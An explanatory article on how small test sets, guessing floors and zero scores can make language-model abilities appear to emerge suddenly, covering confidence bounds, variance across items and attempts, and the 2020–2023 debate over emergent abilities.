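# How few test items, guessing floors and zero scores make AI abilities seem to appear suddenly

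## What a score near zero or near chance can show

Researchers measure a language model's abilities by counting its correct answers to a fixed set of questions. When they test models of increasing size, some abilities seem absent in the small models and present in the large ones. The test itself can cause part of this apparent difference, because it may have few questions or let a model get a fair number right by guessing. Estimating how much the test contributes requires statistics for small counts.

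In a made-up example, a model scores 0 out of 100 on a set of arithmetic problems, and its larger successor scores 12 out of 100. The larger model is almost certainly better, because if the two were equally good, all twelve correct answers would fall to the larger one by luck less than once in 5,000 tests. But the scores don't show that the ability first appeared between the two sizes. A model that solves such problems 1% of the time scores 0 out of 100 in 37% of tests, and a model that solves them 2% of the time does so in 13%. The success rate may have risen to 12% from zero, or from 2%, which would be a sixfold gain.

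An *item* is one question or task in a test. An *attempt* is one answer that the model samples for an item. The same model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next because it picks its words partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* criticises evaluation pipelines for ignoring this variation and treating models as deterministic functions. The *success rate* is the probability that a single attempt at an item is marked correct, and a test's score estimates the average success rate over its items.

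A *scaling curve* plots scores against model size, training compute or training loss (the model's average error in predicting text). Its *onset* is the point where the score first rises visibly above zero or above the score expected from guessing. The onset depends on the test's *resolution*, which *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines as the smallest difference in success rate that an evaluation can detect. With one attempt at each of N items, the score moves in steps of 1/N, and *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) takes that step as the resolution. This is a best case, because random variation can hide differences larger than one step. For example, a score of 12 out of 100 moves in steps of one point, but its standard error (the typical distance between a score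 and the true rate) is over three points.

### The zero floor

The *zero floor* is the range of low success rates that come out as 0% because the model got no items right. If a model has success rate p and makes one independent attempt at each of N items, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For a success rate of 0.1% and 100 items, this is 0.999^100, or about 90%. With 1,000 items, it is still about 37%. The formula also holds for items of varying difficulty if the test's makers drew them at random from a large pool, in which case p is the average success rate over the pool.

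This is enough to make an ability seem to appear suddenly even when the models improve steadily. Suppose four models in a family, each ten times larger than the one before, have success rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. These rates lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The table gives each model's chance of scoring above zero.

| Success rate | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
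| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 items, the curve will usually rise above zero at the third or fourth model, and with 10,000 items at the first or second. Even then, a plot that runs from 0 to 100% can hide the early part of the curve, because a measured 0.1% looks just like zero.

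The same formula also gives the range of success rates compatible with a score of zero. If N independent trials produce no successes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is the p at which that result would have a probability of 5%, so (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 3% for 0 out of 100 and 0.3% for 0 out of 1,000.

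Solving without the approximation gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/N). It matters for tests that are really small:

| Result | Exact upper bound | 3/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 0 of 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 0 of 50 | 6% | 6% |
| 0 of 100 | 3% | 3% |

A model that fails all of ten tasks may still have a success rate of one in four. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne found by a simple search that 3/(N + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact bound even for very small N, so it is the better rule to remember.

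Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or no complications to read each zero as a maximum risk of 3/N, for N above 30. Surgeons hope the true risk is zero, but the mistake is otherwise the same as in the arithmetic example.

The bound is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% there and extends to about 3.7/N, and evaluation reports do not always state which they use. The bound also depends on the method. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that it follows from the one-sided form of the exact Clopper–Pearson method and from none of the other popular frequentist methods. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform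 prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible beforehand, gives almost the same number, but other supposedly neutral priors give different ones.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, conclude from such conflicts that an analyst should include real prior knowledge in the calculation rather than rely on a cautious bound. For a point on a scaling curve, the scores of neighbouring models often provide such knowledge. But using them requires assuming a shape for the curve, which is usually the point in dispute.

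A score of 0 out of 100 rules out success rates much above 3% but is consistent with any lower rate, including zero. So it is not evidence of ability, since a model with no ability would also score 0 every time.

### The chance floor

On a multiple-choice test the trouble sits higher up. The *chance floor* is the score that random guessing earns: 25% with four options, 50% with two. The simplest account of what happens there is a guessing model. Let q be the share of items whose answer the model knows and g the probability that a guess is right. The model gets all of the known items and a fraction g of the rest, so its expected accuracy is

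accuracy = q + (1 − q)g.

A model that knows 2% of four-option items and guesses the rest scores 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25, or 26.5%, on average. This is only 1.5 points above chance, because the model would have guessed a quarter of the items it knows correctly anyway. On 100 items, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so 26 or 27 correct is an ordinary result for a model that knows nothing. It takes several thousand items to distinguish 26.5% from 25% reliably. On a test with open answers, the same model would get about two items in 100 right, compared with none for a model that knows nothing.

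Solving the formula for q gives (accuracy − g)/(1 − g), the usual correction for guessing. By this formula, a model that scores 40% on four-option items knows 20% of them. But the formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options, and either part of that assumption can be false. A model that can rule out two options and then guesses will score 50% without knowing any of the answers. A model that always picks the third option scores whatever share of items have their answer in third place. A model that has learned a common misconception can fall below 25%, where the formula gives a negative share of known items.

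A score of zero on a multiple-choice test with 100 four-option items points to a fault, such as a scoring script that fails to recognise how the model states its choice. A model guessing at random would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting every item wrong.

A model is less likely to score by guessing when answers are open-ended, but it can still happen. Hu and colleagues designed a method for measuring very low success rates and used it only on tasks where random guessing scores zero, because they expected noise from guessing to hide the small gains they were looking for. They still had to remove some items from an open-answer task in which the model names a film from a string of emoji, because some film titles are common words, such as "it", that a model can produce by accident.

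### More items and more attempts

"Sample size" in a test of a language model can mean the number of items or the number of attempts at each item. Adding items widens the sample of questions, while adding attempts makes the estimate for the same questions more precise. People often treat the two as interchangeable, which leads to serious errors when scores are near zero.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from an unseen population of similar questions. Each item has its own success rate P for the model in question. With N items and K attempts at each, the variance of the mean score is

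[Var(P) + E(P(1 − P))/K] / N.

Var(P) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model. It matters because a different draw of items would have been a little easier or harder. E(P(1 − P)) is the noise of a single attempt, averaged over items. An attempt that succeeds with probability P has variance P(1 − P), like the toss of a biased coin. Averaging K attempts per item divides this noise by K but doesn't change Var(P), so only increasing the number of items, N, reduces the contribution of both terms.

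Miller works through a case in which the success rates of items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of those rates, Var(P), is then 1/12, and the average noise variance of a single attempt is 1/6. Making two attempts per item instead of one removes a third of the total variance and making four removes half, but no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds. On a 100-item test, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points with one attempt per item, 3.5 with four, and 2.9 with infinitely many. Using the 400 answers from the four-attempt case on 400 different items instead lowers it to 2.5.

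Miller warns against pooling four attempts at each of 100 items and treating them as 400 independent results. An analyst who does this will also compute a standard error of 2.5 points, which is too small, because even unlimited attempts at those 100 items could not reduce the error that far.

Let P be a model's success rate on an item. Near zero, the balance between Var(P) and E(P(1 − P)) changes, and either term can be larger. Imagine two models that both have an average success rate of 1%. One succeeds on 1% of its attempts at every item. The other always solves one item in a hundred and never solves the rest. A single attempt per item can't distinguish them, because the two terms add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, however the successes are spread across items. On a test of 100 randomly drawn items, each model has a 37% chance of scoring 0.

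If each model gets 100 attempts at each of the 100 items, the model with thinly spread success will practically never fail all 10,000 times. The model that can solve only one item in a hundred still scores zero in 37% of tests, because those tests contain none of the items it can solve.

If a model has no success in 10,000 attempts, with 100 attempts at each of 100 items, the bound on its average success rate *on those items* is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The bound on the share of questions in the wider pool that it can reliably solve is still 3/100. The first bound is the relevant one if only those 100 items matter, because differences between items are then no longer a source of error. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, multiplies the term for differences between items by 1 minus the sampled share of the benchmark. That term is therefore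 zero when the sample is the whole benchmark, and only the noise of repeated calls remains.

On ordinary benchmarks, differences between items are usually the largest source of variation in scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits up the variance of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, for a design with 200 items, four wordings of the prompt and eight repetitions. Differences between items within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, and differences between subjects another 7.7%. In the same study, adding items reduced the error only until the evaluator had used every item in the pool. Averaging over several wordings of the prompt then cut the remaining error by about half. The formula above leaves out variation from prompt wording.

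Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove attempt noise. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one, so repeated attempts agree. In his example of true-or-false items with evenly spread success rates, a temperature of zero rounds every rate to 0 or 1 and triples their variance, Var(P), from 1/12 to 1/4. For weak models, the greater problem is that it can hide ability. An item that the model gets right in 10% of sampled attempts drops to zero whenever some wrong answer is more probable, and a test full of such items would give a score of zero. Where the answer is a single token, the unit of text in which models write, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct token directly from the model, which removes the attempt noise without changing the model's behaviour.

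All of these formulas treat items as independent, but in many test sets they are not. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and some mathematics tests reuse the same problem templates with different numbers. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related items. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, these were three times as large as standard errors that treat the questions as independent.

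*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less precise scores become when test problems share a source. It repeatedly drew tests from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems built from templates. Scores on tests of 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The standard survey formula explains most of this difference. It multiplies the variance by about 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of items per source (here, a template) and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent problems.

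Related test items give less information than the same number of independent ones, and the size of this loss varies from test to test. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same repository, and 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. When a model scores zero, the loss raises the upper limit on its true success rate. If all variants of a template succeed or fail together, 0 out of 100 on items from ten templates is equivalent to 0 out of 10, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 3%.

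The variance formula also gives the smallest difference between two models that a test will usually detect, which is a better measure of resolution than the step of 1/N. Miller estimates that detecting a three-point difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of false alarm, takes 969 independent items, assuming no attempt noise. He recommends about 1,000 items for new tests. In his example with 198 items, the smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one attempt per item and 7.5 points with ten. These figures apply to scores in the middle of the range, where single scores are noisiest. Near zero, both the absolute noise and the differences people are looking for are smaller.

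### Intervals for small test sets

The usual error bar for a score is based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. For a score s on N items with one attempt each, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/N), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s. When s = 0, the standard error is also zero, so a model that has failed all ten tasks gets an error bar of no width, as if its success rate were known exactly.

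Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this in real data. On a 20-item tool-use test and a 15-item mathematics competition, some of the standard intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. In their simulations, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

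The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all success rates, few of which lie near zero, where the shortfall can be much larger. For a model with a true success rate of 1% on 100 items, the standard interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of tests end in a score of zero.

Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues generally advise against it but accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. For weak models, though, whether the method works depends on the expected number of successes, not the number of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a success rate of 0.1% would be expected to get only one right, which is too few for the bell curve to be a useful approximation.

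Bowyer and colleagues suggest two replacements for the bell-curve interval. The Wilson interval still uses the bell-curve approximation, but it tests each candidate success rate using the noise that rate would produce, not the noise at the observed score, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the score is zero. After no successes in N attempts, its upper end is 3.84/(N + 3.84), which is 16% for 0 out of 20. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and, after S successes in N attempts, takes its limits from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. Both take a line or two of code. For the two models in the arithmetic example, the Wilson intervals run from 0 to 3.7% and from 7.0% to 19.8%.

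The exact Clopper–Pearson interval, the source of the rule of three, is the better choice for claiming that a model *cannot* do something, because it contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level. With a true rate of 1% and 100 items, the 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the exact interval 98%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too conservative for general use, since it tends to be wider than necessary.

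## 2020 to 2023: sudden rises in scaling curves and the case that test sets were too small

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its arithmetic results started much of the debate about sudden abilities. The researchers generated 2,000 random items for each type of problem and put worked examples in the prompt before each question (few-shot prompting). They scored by *exact match*, which gives credit only if the whole answer matches the reference answer. The largest model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and scored under 10% on every other kind of arithmetic.

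The table gives few-shot scores on two of the arithmetic tasks and on a 10,000-item task in which the model has to restore a word spelled backwards.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 1.35% | 0.00% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 2.90% | 0.05% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 2.70% | 0.00% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 2.85% | 0.17% |
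| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 4.25% | 0.24% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 6.10% | 0.30% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 7.05% | 0.42% |
| 175 billion | 100.0% | 29.2% | 0.44% |

On a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, the ability to multiply seems to appear suddenly, with seven models near the bottom and one at 29%. But all eight models scored above zero, and even the smallest got 27 of its 2,000 problems right, so zero scores don't explain the apparent jump. The uneven spacing of model sizes matters more. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times as large as the one before, but the last is over 13 times as large. Between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, the score grew 2.5-fold. If it had kept growing at that rate relative to size, the largest model would have scored about 20%. It scored 29.2%, so the rise did speed up, though by much less than the plot suggests.

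The lowest multiplication scores may be a poor measure of the ability to multiply. They stay between 2.7% and 2.9% for models with 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and correct answers to a few easy products, such as 10 × 10, could account for them.

The sudden rise in two-digit addition is harder to attribute to the test. The score goes from 11.9% to 55.5% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, less than a doubling in size, and with 2,000 items the standard error is only about one point. The answers have at most three digits, so even if a model had to get three digits right independently, its success rate per digit would still have to rise from 49% to 82% between those two sizes.

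The reversed words show the opposite problem. The researchers concluded that none of the models could reverse the letters in a word, but the largest model got 44 of 10,000 right. A few of those may be words like "level", which a model can get right by copying. On a test of 100 items, a model with this success rate would score zero 64% of the time, and the slow rise from 0.17% to 0.42% would have been invisible. The small successes were not followed by a large improvement, as the score hardly changed between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

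### BIG-bench and the definition of emergence

By 2022 researchers had many more curves of this kind. BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tasks for language models. Srivastava and colleagues, who presented it that year, used the word "breakthrough" for tasks on which scores stay low over a range of model sizes and then climb steeply. To find candidates, they computed an emergence score for each curve, which Schaeffer and colleagues later reused. Its size is

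(highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step between neighbouring models),

and its sign is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest one. A curve that climbs by equal steps across eight models gets a 7. The GPT-3 multiplication scores in the table get about 20.

The formula ignores how much models differ in size, so it treats the 13-fold gap at the end of the GPT-3 series like any other step. The emergence score also becomes infinite if more than half of the steps are between two scores of zero, because the median step is then zero. A smaller test produces more zeros, so it can raise the emergence score of a model family that is improving steadily.

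In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition that later papers adopted: an ability is emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They added that extrapolating from the smaller models therefore could not have predicted it. On a scaling curve, scores for such an ability stay near random up to some threshold and are well above random beyond it.

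"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score near zero until they reach 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA dialogue models until they reach 68 billion. The paper reports rises at similar sizes for unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters do no better than guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion do much better.

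The model families differ greatly in how closely their sizes are spaced. Wei and colleagues list four sizes of DeepMind's Gopher, and the largest, at 280 billion parameters, is 39 times the size of the next, at 7.1 billion. A score that rises anywhere in that gap will look sudden. Google's PaLM has three sizes, each eight or nine times larger than the one before. LaMDA has thirteen, most of them two to three times larger than the one before. LaMDA's rise in arithmetic scores comes between neighbouring sizes of 29 and 69 billion parameters, so wide gaps cannot fully explain it.

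Item counts differ just as much. A logical arguments test, one of the BIG-bench tasks on the emergent list, has only 32 items, so its score moves in steps of about three points. Wei and colleagues note that this may make the curve noisy. They classified 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and called 67 of them emergent, 25 with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. They set aside three tasks for having too few examples and others for different reasons, such as scores unrelated to model size. Two of them agreed on every task in the emergent group, but they acknowledge that "near-random" has no objective boundary.

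They also caution that a flat curve may rise at a larger scale. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without such a change.

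Model size alone does not determine when an ability appears. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, including naming a film from emoji, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Better training data may be the reason, but nobody had run the experiments needed to separate the possible causes.

### Signs of improvement below the onset

Srivastava and colleagues had already seen that sudden rises depend on the measure. On tasks where the score jumped, the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability a model gives it) improved smoothly with model size. They also discussed whether the choice of metric might partly explain the jumps.

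Wei and colleagues checked whether smaller LaMDA models were improving on six emergent BIG-bench tasks while their scores stayed near zero or chance. For each model, they computed the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-likelihood of the correct text. The loss fell with model size on all six tasks, so the models were improving even at sizes where the usual score showed no improvement, up to about 27 billion parameters.

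Even so, they kept all six tasks on the list, because they could not predict from the loss where the score would start rising sharply. On the three tasks with open answers, the loss curve bent at about the same point as the score curve. They also tried BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, three metrics that give partial credit for text resembling the reference answer, on three open-answer tasks, and the jumps remained. They concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

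The test with partial credit is weaker than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues simulated two partial-credit metrics and found that both change sharply with small changes in the error rate. BLEU, for example, compares sequences of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results. A correct three-word answer has no four-word sequence to match, so one factor is zero and the whole score is zero.

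### Three causes of an apparent jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, at Stanford, combined these observations into a general explanation. They argue that smooth improvement can look sudden for three reasons: the metric distorts it, the test has too few items to measure the success rates of small models, or the curve includes too few large models. They treat the metric as the main cause and the number of items as the second.

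Their argument about the metric relies mostly on BIG-bench. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, over 92% appear under exact match or under a multiple-choice score that gives full credit or none. Only 4 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics show any emergent abilities. When they rescored LaMDA's answers on some multiple-choice tasks with a continuous measure, the jumps disappeared.

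Their argument about resolution starts from a simple model of exact match. Language models write in tokens, and an answer of L tokens counts as correct only if all L are right. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so that loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly with N. If the tokens succeed independently, then

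accuracy ≈ p^L.

Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the answer into the reference. Its average is about L(1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises. The table shows both measures for a five-token answer.

| p, success rate per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Accuracy | Chance of scoring 0 on 100 items | Chance of scoring 0 on 1,000 items |
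|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.24% | 78% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Exact-match scoring and a small test can together hide early improvement. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time gets a five-token answer right only 0.24% of the time, and will usually score zero on a test of 100 items. Raising the per-token rate from 30% to 50% multiplies accuracy by almost thirteen, but on an ordinary plot this is a rise of three points. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26 points, although accuracy less than doubles.

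The number of items needed to see a score above zero grows quickly as p falls. By the rule of three, a test needs about 3/p^L items for a 95% chance of at least one success. For five tokens, this is about 1,200 items at p = 0.3 and 300,000 at p = 0.1. Each extra token multiplies the number by 1/p. Strict scoring of long answers therefore requires far more items than most benchmarks have.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that success on one token is not independent of success on the others, and that their formula is only approximate. It can underestimate or overestimate accuracy. Suppose that p is 0.5 on half the items and 0.1 on the other half. The average is 0.3, but accuracy is 1.6%, over six times the figure in the table, because nearly all the successes come from the easier half. Accuracy is lower than the formula predicts when p differs between positions in the answer. A model that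 always gets four of the five tokens right and never the fifth has an average success rate of 80% per token and an accuracy of zero. Adding items would never produce a success, although the model's answers would look nearly correct by edit distance.

Researchers have to count whole correct answers to show that small models ever get the whole answer right, because a smooth curve for the tokens doesn't prove it.

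### The test with extra items

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its public interface in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

Under exact match, both tasks showed the familiar jump when the answers were four or five digits long. Under token edit distance, scores for the same outputs rose gradually from model to model. When the researchers kept exact match but generated more test items, all four models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

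The account of the experiment omits the number of added items, so it is hard to judge how low the measured success rates were. Guessing rarely works for four-digit addition. The most common sum of two four-digit numbers is 10,999, and a program that always gave that answer would be right once in 9,000 items. On a test of 3,000 items, it would have a 28% chance of getting at least one right. A single success on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence of addition, but ten successes would be strong evidence.

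The multiplication result was less of a discovery, because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had already reported scores above zero for all eight models on a test of 2,000 items. The later plot made the low scores visible by using a logarithmic scale. The four-digit sums are more informative about the zero floor.

The experiment also had the third problem, too few large models. It used only four models, and the largest had 175 billion parameters, 26 times as many as the next largest, with 6.7 billion. The two-digit addition scores from 2020 show how much such a gap can hide. At the four sizes available on the public interface, the scores were 4.1%, 4.5%, 11.9% and 100%. The model with 13 billion parameters, which was not available there, scored 55.5%, about halfway between the last two scores.

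A program can write more arithmetic problems and check the answers, but people have to write each item for most BIG-bench tasks. Hu and colleagues' PassUntil method avoids the need for new items by repeatedly sampling answers to the same items until a set number are correct.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose by changing the metric. They trained small image classifiers whose accuracy on handwritten digits rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only if a classifier got every image in a group right, the smooth curve became a late, steep one. They did something similar with networks that compress and rebuild photographs, counting only the rebuilt images whose error fell below a cut-off. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they cannot show that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

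### Searching many curves for jumps

Another statistical worry is that BIG-bench produces so many curves, with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results for about ten model families. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some curves will probably show a jump by chance, and that claims of emergence may not have allowed for this. They put the number of combinations at about a million. Their own figures multiply to 88,000, but that is still large enough for their warning to apply.

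Small tests make chance jumps far more likely. On a test of 32 four-option items, a model that guesses gets 8 right on average, but it gets 14 or more right in 1.6% of tests. That is a score of about 44% or higher, which looks well above the 25% chance floor on a plot. Across 200 tasks with tests of this size, a model that only guessed would appear to have about three abilities.

The warning about small test sets applies less to the best-known examples. Chance can explain a jump in one noisy curve, but it would rarely make both GPT-3 and LaMDA rise on the same arithmetic task, and it can hardly move a score on 2,000 items by ten points. Schaeffer and colleagues do not estimate how many of the 67 BIG-bench tasks on the list might be false alarms.

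"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones seem to be products of the analysis. The researchers could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla (another DeepMind family) because those models were private. They also allow that some abilities may appear abruptly for reasons unrelated to measurement, while others only seem to.

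Some later summaries are less careful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested, but also presents cross-entropy and token-level probability as following a smooth, predictable power law. Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law as an illustration, and their argument did not require it.

### Replies from Wei and Barak

In the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepts that some abilities that appear suddenly under one metric improve smoothly under another. He does not think this makes them less important, because on many tasks people want an exactly correct answer, such as 38 for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he argues that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help to test whether the model can add. He adds that benchmarks influence research, so they should measure the behaviour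 that researchers care about.

This is a good objection to edit distance, but it does not apply to the experiment with extra items, which never gives partial credit. A success rate of 0.1% under exact match means that one answer in a thousand is completely right. For a user who asks once and needs the right sum, though, a model with that success rate is as useless as one that never succeeds.

If three models score 0%, 0% and 10%, a forecaster gets no hint of the rise before it comes. If finer measurement shows 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the scores already suggest a trend by the second model. For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend using a continuous metric or collecting enough data to measure low success rates on the strict one. Much of their dispute with Wei is therefore about what "present" means in his definition, which sets no minimum success rate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language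 Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under a yes-or-no metric but continuous under a finer one.

Wei's objection about prediction is harder to answer. He writes that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict exact-match scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. His own team had found that cross-entropy was already falling in models too small to show an ability, but they still could not predict the scale at which the ability would appear. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which metrics would rise abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

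Under the p^L model, accuracy on whole answers is hard to predict even when the success rate per token improves smoothly. For an answer of 20 tokens, a success rate of 95% per token gives an accuracy of 36%, and 97% gives 54%, so a two-point error in forecasting the per-token rate becomes an 18-point error in forecasting accuracy. The formula also holds only if success on each token is roughly independent of success on the others.

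Wei also argues that changing the metric doesn't always produce a smooth curve. For transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On other tasks he cites, scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply. A zero floor can flatten the start of a rising curve, but it can't make the curve fall first. He also cites chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Small models do worse with it than when they answer directly, while large models do much better.

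Wei also considers two objections about plotting. Some critics thought the jumps came from putting model size on a logarithmic axis. Wei seems right to reject this. He redrew the arithmetic curve with a linear axis and still found a spike in GPT-3 between 7 and 13 billion parameters, where two-digit addition rose from 11.9% to 55.5%.

Wei's reply about the vertical axis is much weaker. When others suggested logarithmic axes for both size and performance, he plotted the error rate, since accuracy is often zero and zero has no logarithm. He reports that the curve kept its shape. But a logarithmic plot of errors cannot show changes at low success rates. A model that improves from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold gain, lowers its error rate only from 99.99% to 99%. In the GPT-3 multiplication scores, the largest model accounts for 80% of the total rise on an ordinary axis, 82% on a logarithmic error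 axis, and 46% on a logarithmic accuracy axis. Wei avoided the logarithmic accuracy plot because of the zeros, which a larger test could replace with nonzero scores.

Wei concedes that accuracy might rise smoothly if researchers trained models at every size, since one extra parameter would hardly take a model from 50% to 90%. In his view, the flat stretch before the rise would remain, and nobody could predict the rise from it. He contrasts this with GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and says that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Whether the stretch is flat depends on the test. On multiplication, the GPT-3 curve was already rising from 1.3 billion parameters onwards.

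Boaz Barak accepted more of the case against emergence in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The sudden change disappears if we measure the height of the jumps instead of whether they clear the hurdle.

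He still doesn't think all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks require the model to get every step right. In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The formula p^L then describes the task itself as well as the scoring. A model with 80% accuracy per step solves a 20-step problem about 1% of the time, while a model with 99% accuracy per step solves it 82% of the time. A more generous metric would hide that the first model is nearly useless for the task.

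Barak also sees a limit to what smooth measures can forecast. Using them requires knowing which steps a task consists of, and for many real tasks nobody knows the steps until a model or a person has solved them. Researchers may be able to predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which problems it will solve that a model with a tenth of the training compute cannot. He and several colleagues had earlier studied networks learning parity, the task of telling whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. The error dropped abruptly even though the weights on the relevant bits grew gradually. The researchers could track those weights only because they had set the problem themselves and knew which bits were relevant.

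## 2023: counting attempts until the first success

Wei had seen little evidence that measurements on small models could predict strict scores on large ones. OpenAI had published one such forecast in March 2023, in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve some problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. Each task gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model's code must pass every unit test (a small automatic check of what the function returns), so an almost correct program gets no credit.

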